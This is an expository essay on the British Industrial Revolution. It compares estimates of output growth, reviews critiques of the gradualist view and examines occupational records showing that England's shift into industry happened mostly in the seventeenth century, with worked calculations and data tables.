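Walther Hoffmann's index of industrial production, published in 1955, and Deane and Cole's national accounts both showed rapid growth from the late eighteenth century. Deane and Cole estimated that total output grew by about 3 per cent a year in the early nineteenth century and industrial output by about 4 per cent. In *British Industrialization Before 1841*, Harley (1982) used new indices to show that industry had grown about a third more slowly than the existing estimates implied. Nicholas Crafts was independently reaching similar conclusions, which he extended to the whole economy in a 1985 book. Crafts and Harley defended their shared position in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (1992).

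These revisions imply that eighteenth-century Britain was richer than previously estimated. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* points out that estimates of the economy's size in the mid-nineteenth century have hardly changed since Deane and Cole. If output reached a known level after growing for 70 years at 2 per cent a year instead of 3, it must have started about twice as high. Harley accordingly found that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century was nearly double the earlier figure.

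Broadberry and van Leeuwen's *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (2010) contains the first annual series for British GDP in this period. They and three co-authors published a longer version as a book in 2015. The table compares their growth rates with those of Crafts and Harley, in per cent a year.

| Period | Industry, Crafts and Harley | Industry, Broadberry and van Leeuwen | Total output, Crafts and Harley | Total output, Broadberry and van Leeuwen | Output per person, Broadberry and van Leeuwen |
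|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 1760–1780 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.96 | 2.18 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 0.56 |
| 1801–1830 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 1.90 | 1.69 | 0.25 |
| 1830–1870 | 3.06 | 3.01 | – | 2.40 | 1.22 |

In Broadberry and van Leeuwen's series, the growth rate of industry more than doubled between the second and third periods, and that of total output nearly doubled. This was a substantial acceleration from a low base, but average income did not grow by more than 1 per cent a year until after 1830. The figures for output per person are also the least reliable, because single years such as 1801 and 1830 fall at different points in the business cycle. When Broadberry and van Leeuwen compare ten-year averages instead, their estimate of growth per person in the early nineteenth century rises from 0.25 to 0.42 per cent a year.

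The two sets of industrial figures agree closely, but their agreement is weak confirmation because Broadberry and van Leeuwen reused most of the earlier industrial series and applied very similar weights. They did more new work on farming, where they found growth of 0.74 per cent a year in 1760–80, compared with Crafts and Harley's 0.13 per cent.

Antràs and Voth (2000), in *Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution*, provide a more independent check by estimating productivity growth from wages, rents and returns on capital instead of from output. This works because if an economy produces more from the same inputs, somebody must receive the gain through one of these payments. They found that productivity growth was close to zero in 1770–1800 and faster in 1800–30, which supports the gradualist account.

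### From cotton to average income

Growth in a total is roughly the average of growth in its parts, weighted by their shares. In 1801, farming made up 30.9 per cent of British output, industry 31.9 and services 37.2. Between 1780 and 1801, Broadberry and van Leeuwen have farm output growing by 1.11 per cent a year, industrial output by 2.18 and services by 1.40:

0.309 × 1.11 + 0.319 × 2.18 + 0.372 × 1.40 = 1.56

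This is almost exactly their figure for total output. Population grew by 0.97 per cent a year, so output per person grew by a little under 0.6 per cent a year.

The same calculation works within industry. Cotton's increase of 2,200 per cent over 45 years is about 7.2 per cent a year, and iron's 350 per cent is about 3.4. Harley put each at about 6 per cent of industrial output. Most other industries grew by between 40 and 200 per cent over the period, or 0.75 to 2.5 per cent a year. If they averaged 1 per cent, industry as a whole grew by 1.5 per cent:

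0.06 × 7.2 + 0.06 × 3.4 + 0.88 × 1.0 = 1.5

Cotton contributed 0.43 percentage points of this industrial growth. Industry was about a third of the economy, so cotton added only about 0.14 points to national growth.

Hoffmann had figures for only 56 per cent of industrial output. He scaled up the weights of the industries he could measure until they added up to 100 per cent, which roughly doubled the weights of cotton and iron, to 12 per cent each on Harley's reckoning:

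0.12 × 7.2 + 0.12 × 3.4 + 0.76 × 1.0 = 2.0

Over 45 years, growth of 2 per cent a year raises output by 144 per cent, while growth of 1.5 per cent a year raises it by 95 per cent. Hoffmann in effect assumed that the industries he could not measure grew as fast as the average of those he could, including cotton and iron. Harley assumed they grew like the measured industries other than cotton and iron. Neither had data for the missing industries, but Harley's assumption is more plausible, because cotton and iron were unusual and Hoffmann had already counted them in full.

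Even after correcting Hoffmann's mistake, estimates of industrial growth depend on which year's weights are used, because an industry that grows 23-fold is unlikely to keep the same share of output. Suppose cotton and iron each made up 6 per cent of industry in 1770, and a statistician values all later output at 1770 prices. The growth rates above then imply industrial growth of about 2.5 per cent a year. If they each made up 6 per cent in 1815, and the statistician uses 1815 prices, the same rates imply only 1.2 per cent. The choice matters because cotton became much cheaper. Harley (2019), in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*, reports that by the late 1820s the relative price of a standard piece of printing cloth was about a fifth of its level in the early 1780s. Early prices therefore put a very high value on the much larger quantity of cloth produced later. Broadberry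 and van Leeuwen limit this problem for the economy's three main sectors by using four successive sets of weights between 1700 and 1870.

### What Berg and Hudson thought the estimates missed

Berg and Hudson argued that the new figures were too unreliable to support the gradualist case and were probably too low. They also thought Crafts was wrong to equate the Industrial Revolution with a marked change in the growth rate, since an economy could be transformed without one.

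Some of the underlying data were poor. Crafts took the relative sizes of sectors partly from tables of occupations based on burial records. Peter Lindert, who helped compile the tables, warned that the numbers for large groups such as industry and farming could be wrong by as much as 60 per cent. Crafts's coal figures were also 14 to 24 per cent lower than a rival series for 1750–1815. But an error in the level of output does not necessarily mean an error in its growth rate. Even if the coal shortfall had widened from 14 to 24 per cent over those 65 years, Crafts would have understated coal's growth by only about 0.2 percentage points a year.

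Berg and Hudson also listed industries that the estimates left out, including food processing, metal wares, furniture, chemicals and engineering. They suspected that many of the most inventive firms were small and left few records. If Hoffmann's missing 44 per cent of industry grew by 2 per cent a year instead of 1, industrial growth in the example above would rise from 1.5 to nearly 2 per cent. The effect on the whole economy would be smaller, because 44 per cent of industry was only about 14 per cent of total output in 1801. To add one point to national growth, the missing industries would have had to grow by about 8 per cent a year instead of 1, which is faster than cotton grew.

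Services were a larger gap in the evidence, as Crafts had little direct data on transport, finance or shops. Berg and Hudson thought this hid large improvements. Broadberry and van Leeuwen later filled part of the gap with annual measures of transport, distribution and finance. They found that services grew by 1.07 per cent a year between 1700 and 1830, almost the same as Crafts and Harley's 1.05. Domestic service remains a gap, because they assumed that it grew in line with population.

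New and better goods are harder to account for. National accounts work best when an economy makes more of the same things. Berg and Hudson pointed out that eighteenth-century firms often changed what they made, as when makers of small metal goods replaced precious metals with cheap alloys. Suppose buyers liked an alloy buckle nearly as much as a silver one. The cheaper buckle would make them better off, but an index based on the value of the metal would show a fall in output. New goods also tend to start out expensive and quickly become cheaper, so their measured growth depends heavily on which year's prices a historian uses. Nobody has the records to correct for these problems across the whole economy.

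Berg and Hudson also objected to dividing the economy into a modern part, led by cotton, and a stagnant traditional part. Cotton manufacturers ran steam-powered spinning mills while employing large numbers of handloom weavers at home. In West Yorkshire, artisan clothmakers jointly built mills for some processes and did the rest by hand. Peter Stubs of Warrington was an innkeeper, brewer and file-maker who used the dregs from his beer barrels to strengthen his files. These cases make it hard to say which businesses were "traditional", and they are good evidence that invention was not confined to factories. They do not show that national output grew faster, because a business's output counts towards the national total whichever sector it is assigned to.

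#### Women's and children's work

Official statistics and wage books mostly left out women and children, although employers were hiring them in growing numbers. Some machines suited children's bodies, such as the early spinning jenny, whose horizontal wheel was most comfortable for workers aged nine to twelve. Berg and Hudson think women's and children's part in manufacturing for the market probably peaked during the Industrial Revolution. In the 1851 census, women made up 30 per cent of people with a recorded occupation and 49 per cent of those in textiles, according to a table reproduced by the historian Joyce Burnette.

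Counting women and children properly would improve the history of work, but it would not necessarily raise the growth estimates. The output figures mostly come from goods produced, so a yard of cloth is included whoever wove it. If women and children worked more hours than historians have counted, labour grew faster than the estimates show, and productivity grew more slowly. Mechanization also took work away from many women, who, Harley notes, had earned money by hand spinning before machines replaced them.

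#### Regions

British output of woollen textiles rose by 150 per cent during the eighteenth century, or only about 0.9 per cent a year. Over the same period, Yorkshire's share rose from around 20 per cent to around 60 per cent. If national woollen output in 1700 was 100, Yorkshire's output rose from 20 to 150, or by about 2 per cent a year, while output elsewhere rose from 80 to only 100. Berg and Hudson argue that growth on this scale required new kinds of credit, organization and marketing, and changed social relations in the region. Wages in the industrializing north rose relative to those elsewhere between 1760 and the 1790s, as other areas stagnated or lost work.

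This is their best example of real change that doesn't show up in a national figure. The figure of 0.9 per cent is correct, but someone in Leeds and someone in a declining cloth town could have had opposite experiences over the same period.

### Temin's evidence from exports

Berg and Hudson had little direct evidence of how productive the other industries were. Temin (1997), in *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, looked for evidence in foreign trade records.

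He began by showing why Crafts and Harley thought technical progress was confined to so few industries. Deirdre McCloskey had estimated productivity gains in textiles, iron and transport from those industries' own records, and had estimated farming separately. She subtracted these contributions from national productivity growth of 1.19 per cent a year in 1780–1860, leaving 0.55 percentage points for the rest of the economy. Crafts kept her industry figures but replaced the national figure with his own, 0.71 per cent, which left only 0.07 points. Harley's later version left 0.02. The estimate for the rest of the economy fell almost to zero because the national total was lower, although neither man had found new evidence about how potters or hatters worked.

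Temin's test uses David Ricardo's theory of trade, extended to many goods. In this theory, a country exports a good if its productivity advantage in making it is larger than the gap between its wages and foreign wages. Suppose British wages are 1.5 times foreign wages, and British hatters make 1.6 times as many hats a day as foreign ones. British hats are slightly cheaper, so Britain exports them. If a boom in cotton then raises British wages to 1.8 times the foreign level, and British hatters don't become more productive too, British hats become more expensive than foreign ones. Britain will stop exporting hats and may import them.

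Temin concluded from Britain's exports that many industries had been improving. If progress had been confined to a few, exports of other manufactures should have shrunk. Cotton's share of manufactured exports did rise, from 18 per cent in 1794–96 to 53 per cent in 1834–36, and the share of manufactures other than cotton, wool and iron fell from 44 to 28 per cent. But that share recovered to 36 per cent by 1854–56, when total exports were much larger, and Britain was still selling linen, cutlery, brassware, earthenware, soap and hats abroad.

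The range of exports is weaker evidence of widespread improvement than it first appears, because Britain already exported a wide range of manufactures in the mid-eighteenth century, and an industry could keep an old advantage without improving much. Harley reports that American colonists bought nearly two-thirds of the newer kinds of these earlier exports. The test also assumes that each worker's output of a good stays the same however much the country produces, which is a poor description of farming on a crowded island.

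### Harley and Crafts's answer

Harley and Crafts (2000) replied in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* with a general-equilibrium model of the economies of Britain and the rest of the world. A computer solves the model's equations to find the prices at which supply equals demand in every market at once.

An earlier version, *Productivity of growth during the First Industrial Revolution* (Harley and Crafts, 1998), sets out the procedure. Harley and Crafts started from accounts of the British economy in 1841 and worked back to 1770. They cut Britain's labour and capital to less than half, raised the real cost of making cotton goods about sixfold, doubled it for other textiles and raised it by about 70 per cent for metals. They also made farming less productive. They left technology unchanged in "other traded manufactures", a group that corresponds roughly to Temin's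 remaining exports. If Temin was right, exports from this group should have grown much less in the model than they did in reality.

| Trade, 1770 to 1841 | Estimated growth | Growth in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton exports | 253-fold | 239-fold |
| Other textile exports | 1.6-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Metal exports | 4.5-fold | 31.1-fold |
| Other manufactured exports | 2.1-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Imports of food and other temperate farm goods | 6.8-fold | 15.3-fold |

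In the model, the other exports grew about as much as in the records without any technical progress, mainly because Britain had to pay for more imported food. Its population rose about two and a quarter times between 1770 and 1840, and farmers could not increase output in proportion because land was limited. Cotton exports could not pay for all the extra food because their price was falling so quickly. Between 1815 and 1840, cotton output and exports rose more than fivefold, but the price of cotton goods fell by about half relative to imports. Older industries therefore had to sell more abroad as well. They could do so partly because their goods differed enough from foreign ones that many customers did not regard the two as close substitutes.

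The result depends heavily on the limits to farming. When Harley and Crafts removed them, other manufactured exports grew only 1.2-fold. In a version that let consumers switch more easily between manufactures, they also added technical progress in these industries. With productivity growth of 0.2 per cent a year, exports grew 2.3-fold, still close to the records, but with 0.5 per cent they grew 3.4-fold, more than the records show. Harley and Crafts concluded that Temin's evidence justified only a slight revision. Allowing for progress of 0.2 per cent a year would raise estimated national productivity growth from 0.55 to 0.59 per cent.

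This is a good answer to the claim that Britain's exports rule out narrow progress, but it is weaker as evidence that progress was narrow. The model badly overstates the growth of metal exports and food imports. Output of the other traded manufactures grows 2.8-fold in the model, compared with an estimated fourfold, so these industries may have improved more than Harley and Crafts allowed. Harley later acknowledged that they had chosen many of the model's settings without serious statistical estimation, although they found that plausible alternatives made little difference.

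### How much growth the totals could miss

The gradualists are wrong about timing only if historians have missed growth that itself began suddenly. Overlooked quality improvements worth half a percentage point a year in every period would raise growth throughout but leave the acceleration unchanged. Improvements that began with the new machines would make the acceleration larger. If industrial goods improved by an unrecorded 1 per cent a year after 1780 and not at all before, national growth in 1780–1801 would be about 1.9 per cent instead of 1.5. Growth in output per person would change much more in proportion, from 0.56 to nearly 0.9 per cent. The case against a jump in average income is therefore less secure than the case against a jump in total output.

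Larger corrections have a different problem, because they lower the estimate of British income in 1760. Adding a full percentage point to annual growth between 1760 and 1830, while keeping the later level of output, would halve that estimate. Britain would then have been very poor for a country in which well under half of men worked in farming.

The totals can also overstate how much British consumers gained from growth. Historians estimate output from quantities, so they count exported cloth in full even when the same amount of cloth pays for fewer imports. Harley cites estimates that British export prices fell by nearly half relative to import prices between 1800 and 1850. Foreign customers got much of the benefit of cheaper cotton, and in theory a country can become poorer by producing more of its main export. Correcting for this would lower the growth of British real incomes, whereas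 most of Berg and Hudson's corrections would raise it.

In *Precocious British Industrialization*, Crafts and Harley describe Britain as remarkable mainly for the change in its economic structure, because an unusually large share of its labour force already worked in industry before the move to free trade in the 1840s. They never argued that slow growth meant little had changed. Historians can date the shift to industry from records of people's occupations, without estimating how much workers produced.

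## Industrial employment in England before 1750

By 1701, more than two in five men in England and Wales worked in manufacturing or construction, almost the same proportion as in 1851. In *When did England and Wales industrialise?*, the historian Leigh Shaw-Taylor concludes that men moved into industry mainly between 1550 and 1700, long before the cotton mills. Most historians, including Crafts and Harley, had assumed that workers left farming for industry during the Industrial Revolution. Shaw-Taylor and Tony Wrigley founded the Occupational Structure of Britain project at Cambridge around 2001 to find out what people did for a living between 1379 and 1911.

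### Taxes, baptisms and wills

The census gives reliable figures for men's occupations from 1841. For 1813–20, historians can use baptism registers, because a new law required Anglican clergy to record the occupation of each child's father. The project's researchers collected these entries for nearly all of the 11,400 parishes. Before 1813, clergy recorded occupations only if they or their bishop wanted to. About one parish in nine has usable entries for the early eighteenth century, and outside London hardly any have them for the years before 1700.

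The earliest evidence comes from the poll tax of 1381, whose collectors listed occupations in some towns and villages. Richard Smith estimates from these lists that just under 17 per cent of men worked in industry. The project has no reliable figure between then and 1601. Shaw-Taylor (2026), in *The occupational structure of Britain c.1379-1911*, infers from other historians' work that most of the increase came after 1550, but he does not yet have the occupational data to confirm it.

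For 1600–1800 the project relies mainly on wills and probate inventories, which are lists of a dead person's goods. These provide more than a million observations, spread over most of the country. But people with little property seldom left either document, and about four in five male householders who died between 1600 and 1850 left no probate record. In Cheshire around 1817, a farmer was twelve times as likely to leave one as a weaver, and twenty-five times as likely as a labourer. A simple count of wills would therefore greatly overstate the number of farmers relative to weavers.

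### How Keibek corrected for wealth

Sebastian Keibek solved most of this problem in his doctoral research at Cambridge. His basic idea, as Shaw-Taylor describes it in *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?*, was to compare wills with baptism registers wherever both survive.

Keibek began with parishes that had both baptism registers and probate records for the same years. For each occupation, he divided the number of fathers in the registers by the number of men in the probate records. The resulting calibration factor is high for occupations whose members rarely left wills. He then multiplied the probate counts by these factors everywhere, including in parishes with no usable registers.

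With the correction factor for farmers set at 1, the national factor around 1817 was about 13 for weavers and 7 for shoemakers. If the wills from a district name 60 farmers, 6 weavers and 6 shoemakers, farmers make up 83 per cent of the men named. Multiplying by the factors gives 60 farmers, 78 weavers and 42 shoemakers, which lowers the farmers' share to 33 per cent. Keibek used more than a hundred such factors, because even within one industry a rich clothier was much more likely to leave a will than a poor weaver.

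Labourers made up 30 per cent of fathers in the registers of 1813–20, but "labourer" could mean a man who worked on a farm, a building site or a dock. Keibek therefore used regressions to estimate how many labourers worked in each sector, taking account of the area, elevation and quality of local farmland.

The correction works only if the factors hold in places and periods without registers. Keibek tested this for southern England by correcting each county's wills with factors from the other counties. The results accounted for 89 to 97 per cent of the variation in occupational shares. Factors from around 1817 also gave nearly correct results for 1710, so the bias seems to have changed little in a century.

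The seventeenth-century figures are less certain. Keibek had almost no registers from before 1700, so he projected the factors backwards, using militia lists to adjust those for farmers and textile workers. He also lacked probate data for counties that held nearly a quarter of the population in 1700, including most of Yorkshire and the area around London. He put the margin of error for the share of men in farming and mining in 1601 at about 3.5 percentage points either way, which is large but much smaller than the change he found over the next hundred years.

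### A century of change, then a plateau

Keibek's estimates for men aged twenty and over are below, in per cent. Fishing and forestry account for the small remainder.

| Year | Farming | Mining | Manufacturing and construction | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1601 | 63.8 | 0.4 | 28.0 | 7.4 |
| 1701 | 45.3 | 1.1 | 41.7 | 11.5 |
| 1761 | 39.9 | 1.9 | 43.1 | 14.6 |
| 1817 | 37.4 | 3.3 | 42.7 | 16.1 |
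| 1851 | 27.5 | 5.1 | 44.7 | 22.1 |

The secondary sector (manufacturing and construction) increased its share of employment by nearly 14 percentage points in the seventeenth century and only 3 in the next 150 years. The University of Cambridge's *‘Nation of makers’*, which announced the project's results in April 2024, gave the seventeenth-century rise as 28 to 42 per cent, Keibek's rounded estimate. Shaw-Taylor has since used 30 and 43 per cent without giving a reason for the revision, which barely changes the size of the increase.

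Services grew more than industry during the Industrial Revolution. Shaw-Taylor, in *The growth of the service sector*, reports that services' share of male workers rose from 15 per cent in 1801 to 36 per cent in 1901. Many of the new jobs were in transporting and trading what farms and factories produced.

The seventeenth-century increase covered many trades. Textiles contributed 3.0 of the 13.7 points, building 2.3, and metalworking, shoemaking and tailoring between 1.1 and 1.4 each. Other trades made up the rest. Much of this work was for local customers, who were buying more shoes, clothes and tools and living in better houses. France had no comparable industrial workforce. Only about 16 per cent of French men worked in the secondary sector at the start of the eighteenth century, according to research by Alexis Litvine that Shaw-Taylor cites.

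### Rival estimates

Wallis, Colson and Chilosi (2018), in *Structural Change and Economic Growth in the British Economy*, also date the change to the seventeenth century. They estimated men's occupations for England and Wales, and for individual counties, from a large sample of probate and apprenticeship records. The share of men working in farming fell rapidly in England between the early seventeenth century and the beginning of the eighteenth, but changed little in Wales. They describe the mid-seventeenth century as a turning point. This fits Keibek's series fairly well, in which industry's share rose fastest between 1621 and 1661.

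Both studies depend heavily on wills, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Keibek also criticized an earlier version of the work by Wallis and colleagues for testing whether changes in the wealth bias could have caused the trend, without removing the bias. The apprenticeship records are a better check. Wallis and colleagues compare the two sources in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The seventeenth century was a special time in Britain* (2018). Farming declined faster in the apprenticeship records than in the wills, and industry grew more slowly before 1650 but reached a similar level by 1660–79.

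Gregory Clark, Joseph Cummins and Brock Smith had earlier used wills to argue that employment had not changed, finding that 59 per cent of men worked in farming or fishing in both 1560–79 and 1652–60. But in the 1650s, under the republic, a single court in London handled probate for the whole country. Compared with the decades before and after, the yearly number of people whose estates went through probate fell by 18 per cent in Bedfordshire but by 90 per cent in Cumberland, far from London. The wills from the two periods therefore cover different selections of people, so the matching figures are weak evidence of stability.

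Older estimates of employment came mostly from social tables, in which contemporaries listed the number of families in each rank and occupation. Gregory King drew up the best-known table, for 1688, to show that war taxes were ruining landowners, and he took little trouble over craftsmen. When Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson revised the tables in 1982, they multiplied his figure for industry by almost four to reach one they thought plausible. Crafts and Broadberry both worked from the revised tables but got very different results. The figures below are percentages of workers in industry, this time including mining.

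| Date | Crafts | Broadberry and co-authors, men only | Keibek, men only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 18.5 | 32.3 | 41.5 |
| 1759 | 23.8 | 32.3 | 45.1 |
| 1801–03 | 24.7 | 35.9 | 44.9 |
| 1841 | 40.5 | – | 48.0 |

Much of the gap between Crafts's and Broadberry's estimates of industrial employment comes from how they classify labourers. Crafts put them all in farming, while Broadberry and his co-authors used a ratio from 1522 to put nearly a third in industry. Little evidence supports either choice.

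Even without the evidence from wills, baptism registers suggest that Crafts's figures are too low. In 2014 Shaw-Taylor and Wrigley used the registers to estimate that 37 per cent of men worked in manufacturing and construction around 1710. Keibek thinks this is too low, because many "urban" parishes in their sample included farming villages. If 37 per cent is right, the share rose by about five points over the next century, so calling it "flat" would be a slight exaggeration, but the rise would still be much smaller than the shift Crafts described.

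### Industry in cottages

Before factories, much manufacturing took place in people's homes, and half of all manufacturing employment in 1700 was in the countryside. Merchants supplied wool to rural weavers and sold the finished cloth, sometimes abroad. Other households made nails or scythes. Shaw-Taylor compares these networks to factories without machines, spread over hundreds of households. He suggests that English producers had more freedom than their rivals on the Continent, where guilds and local tolls often restricted trade. Around Leiden, for example, the authorities banned rural textile production.

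Almost every county industrialized in the seventeenth century. Norfolk, which made worsted cloth, became the most industrial, with 63 per cent of its men in industry by 1700. It then lost most of its cloth trade, and industry's share fell to 39 per cent during the eighteenth century, while farming's rose from 28 to 51 per cent. In Lancashire, industry's share rose from 42 per cent in 1660 to 61 per cent in 1750, before the spinning jenny was invented, as the share of men in textiles doubled from 15 to 30 per cent.

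While the national figures were flat, industry moved on a large scale from the south and east to the north-west and the Midlands. Lancashire, Cheshire and the West Riding of Yorkshire had just over a tenth of the country's male textile workers in 1601 and nearly three-quarters by the early nineteenth century. Between 1761 and 1817, industry's share of employment fell in most counties. Shaw-Taylor thinks coal was a major reason for this shift, because industry gathered on the coalfields.

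Berg and Hudson had used the output of woollen cloth to make a similar argument about regions, and the occupational records support it. But the county figures vary in quality. Shaw-Taylor advises readers to ignore Devon's apparent industrialization at a time when its neighbours were deindustrializing, because German bombing in 1942 destroyed most of the county's probate records.

### Second jobs, women and miners

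Records usually give a man one occupation, but many craftsmen's households also farmed. Studies of probate inventories found animals, crops or other signs of farming among the possessions of between 47 and 88 per cent of craftsmen. If these men spent half their time farming, the project has overstated the amount of industrial labour.

Keibek replies that inventories exaggerate second jobs for the same reason they exaggerate the number of farmers. A weaver with cows was richer than one without, so he was more likely to leave an inventory. After correcting for wealth, Keibek found that second jobs were about half as common as the inventories suggest. He also concluded that wives, children and servants did most of this extra work. This is a good defence of the figures for men, but it also means that a man's occupation is a poor guide to what the rest of his household did, since a weaver's wife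 might keep cows and a farmer's wife might spin.

Women's work is the largest gap in the evidence. Baptism registers leave out mothers' occupations, and Keibek's probate data include a useful occupation for fewer than 1 per cent of women. He made rough estimates for both sexes by applying ratios of women to men in each trade, which Shaw-Taylor and Xuesheng You had worked out mainly from later censuses. By these estimates, the secondary sector's share of all workers rose from 33.5 per cent in 1601 to 47.7 per cent in 1701, then fell to 41.7 per cent by 1801, mainly because machines replaced women's hand spinning. Textiles employed a quarter of all workers in 1701 and about an eighth in 1801.

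If this is roughly right, industry's share of employment shrank during the first decades of the Industrial Revolution. But the ratios are partly guesses. For clothing, Shaw-Taylor and You chose them by assuming that the trade's overall share did not decline, so the stable share in their estimates comes from that assumption.

Whether mining counts as industry also affects how flat the plateau looks. The economist Brad DeLong, in *England ca. 1900 as the Only True Steampower-Industrial Society EVAR*, noticed that the project's website counted mining as part of the secondary sector, while its graph evidently did not. He was right about the graph, and the choice makes more difference at later dates. With miners included, industry's share of men in Keibek's estimates was 28.4 per cent in 1601, 42.8 in 1701, 46.0 in 1817 and 49.8 in 1851. The share therefore rose by 7 points after 1701, compared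 with 3 when miners are excluded. That is still only about half the seventeenth-century increase, and more than half of it came after 1817.

DeLong also warns that a stable share of workers in industry doesn't mean industry was stagnant, because the population was growing fast. The number of men in manufacturing and construction rose from 628,000 in 1701 to just over 2 million in 1851. Their share hardly changed because the number of other workers also roughly tripled.

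### More workers or more output per worker

Shaw-Taylor argues that before 1700 England increased its industrial output mainly by employing more workers, such as weavers, and that after 1750 it relied increasingly on producing more per worker. He calls the earlier process labour-intensive industrialization and the later one technology-intensive.

The earlier process still required progress, much of it in farming. The share of working men who farmed fell from 64 per cent in 1601 to 45 per cent in 1701. If diets, foreign trade, and women's and children's share of farm work had stayed the same, each man on the land would have been feeding about 40 per cent more people by 1701. The real improvement could have been larger or smaller, but food supplies did become more secure. A famine in 1597–98 killed between 1 and 2 per cent of the population of England and Wales. In the 1690s, bad harvests killed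 about a tenth of the people of Scotland and France, but apparently nobody in England starved. This evidence fits the estimate by Bouscasse and colleagues that productivity growth began around 1600.

After 1750, factory workers with machines produced far more than hand workers. Higher output per worker need not raise industry's share of employment. Suppose each worker makes twice as much cloth, the price halves and customers buy twice as much. The industry then employs the same number of people and takes in the same revenue. If customers bought only 50% more cloth, a quarter of the workers would lose their jobs.

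A flat share alone cannot show which of these things happened, because the share would also be flat if nothing had changed. To tell them apart, one also has to subtract growth in the number of workers from estimated output growth, which gives the growth in output per worker.

Broadberry and van Leeuwen's figures imply that British industrial output grew by about 2.2 per cent a year between 1761 and 1841, while the male labour force of England and Wales grew by about 1.0 per cent. On Keibek's figures, industry's share of that labour force barely changed, so the number of industrial workers also grew by about 1.0 per cent a year, and output per worker by about 1.1 per cent. On Crafts's figures, industry's share rose from 23.8 to 40.5 per cent, which adds about 0.6 points to the annual growth in workers and leaves about 0.5 per cent for output per worker.

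The comparison is rough, partly because Crafts's figure for 1841 includes women, children and Scotland. But Shaw-Taylor reports a similar result from the project's estimates for both sexes, with labour productivity in manufacturing growing twice as fast as Crafts and Broadberry had calculated. If industry already had a large workforce in 1760, each worker must have been producing less than Crafts thought, so output per worker had to rise further to reach its later level. Shaw-Taylor infers that new technology spread well beyond the few industries that Crafts and Harley had identified. Faster average growth does not prove this, because very rapid progress in cotton and iron could also raise the average.

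The new employment figures barely change estimates of average income growth, since they mostly revise where people worked and not how much the country produced. If productivity grew faster in industry, it must have grown more slowly elsewhere. Crafts's shares imply that the number of farm workers hardly changed between 1759 and 1841, while Keibek's imply that it grew by about 0.6 per cent a year, which lowers the growth of output per farm worker by the same amount. Crafts and Harley had found that labour productivity rose faster in farming than in industry, which is a strange result for an industrial revolution. Their finding depended on underestimating the number of industrial workers in the eighteenth century.

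## Productivity growth from 1600 and its rise after 1800

The occupational records suggest that English farmers and craftsmen were becoming more productive in the seventeenth century, but cannot show by how much. Bouscasse and colleagues (2025) estimate that productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600, then grew by about 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and by about 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. By these estimates, growth rose in two steps, and the step at the Industrial Revolution was only slightly larger than the one around 1600. In 2021, the same economists had estimated a far larger second step, from 4 to 18 per cent a decade.

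### Why wages are a poor guide to progress

Historians know more about wages and population before 1700 than about output, but rising wages are not always a sign of progress. The real wages of unskilled English building workers rose by 161 per cent between 1270 and 1440. Plague roughly halved the population between 1300 and 1450, which left more land for each survivor. Wages fell again as the population recovered between 1450 and 1600.

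In 1630, England had almost exactly the same population and real wage as in 1300. If methods had improved much in between, the same number of people on the same land would have earned more. After 1630, wages were higher than they had been in earlier centuries when the population was the same size, as would happen if methods had improved.

### From wages to productivity

Bouscasse and colleagues turn this reasoning into an estimate by using a labour demand curve, which gives the wage that employers will pay for each quantity of labour. Their simplest version is:

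W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α

This has the same form as the formula for income in a Malthusian economy, with A for productivity, Z for land and L for labour. W is the real daily wage, and the exponent α measures how steeply wages fall as labour increases. In logarithms, written in lower case, the equation becomes:

w = φ − αl + a

Here φ is a constant that combines the fixed terms. If α is known, wages and population are enough to calculate productivity. Suppose α is 0.70, wages rise by 10 per cent and the workforce grows by 20 per cent. Productivity must then have risen by 25 per cent, more than twice as much as wages, because 1.10 × 1.20^0.70 = 1.25.

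A simple regression of wages on population would give the wrong α. In a Malthusian economy, better methods also increase the population, so the regression would mix the effect of productivity with the effect of population. Bouscasse and colleagues needed a change in population that productivity had not caused, so they used the Black Death. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and estimated α at 0.70. They skipped the 1350s because the 1351 Statute of Labourers was meant to hold wages at their level before the plague.

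Their full model adds an equation for population:

population growth = ω + γ × (log income in the previous decade) + shocks

The constant ω sets the underlying growth rate, and γ measures how strongly population responds to income. The shocks include plagues. In the 2021 version, Bouscasse and colleagues explain that this equation helps distinguish a plague from an improvement in methods. Wages jump in both cases. After a plague, population drops at once and then slowly recovers, while after a lasting improvement it grows slowly and stays larger.

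The method assumes that employers pay workers the value of what an extra worker adds to output, which is a strong assumption for medieval England. If employers always underpaid by the same proportion, only φ would change, not the growth estimates. But if workers gradually gained more freedom to bargain, their higher pay would show up as productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues think this happened too slowly to matter much. They also use the wages of builders, who were freer than most farm workers.

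### How firm the dates and rates are

Growth of 2 per cent a decade would double productivity in about 350 years, and growth of 5 per cent in about 140. The second rate is close to the 0.55 per cent a year that Harley and Crafts used for the whole economy, though they derived theirs from estimates of output. The 95 per cent ranges are 1 to 4 per cent a decade for the first period and 3 to 8 per cent for the second, so the increase between the periods could have been much smaller or larger than 3 points.

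The most likely start date for productivity growth is 1600, but this is not certain. In the simple version, Bouscasse and colleagues put the probability that growth began before 1640 at 59 per cent, and before 1680 at 73 per cent. This leaves about one chance in four that it began around the time of the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the Crown, or later. They find no jump after the Civil War or the Glorious Revolution. Growth in the simple version averages 3.2 per cent a decade in 1600–40, 4.2 per cent in 1640–80 and 4.5 per cent in 1680–1810.

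The 2025 article is weaker evidence about the date of the second step, because Bouscasse and colleagues fixed it at 1810 in advance. In 2021 they had estimated the date from the data, and only 1800 and 1810 fitted well. Their model also assumes that average growth stays constant between breaks, so the estimates would show steps even if growth had accelerated smoothly.

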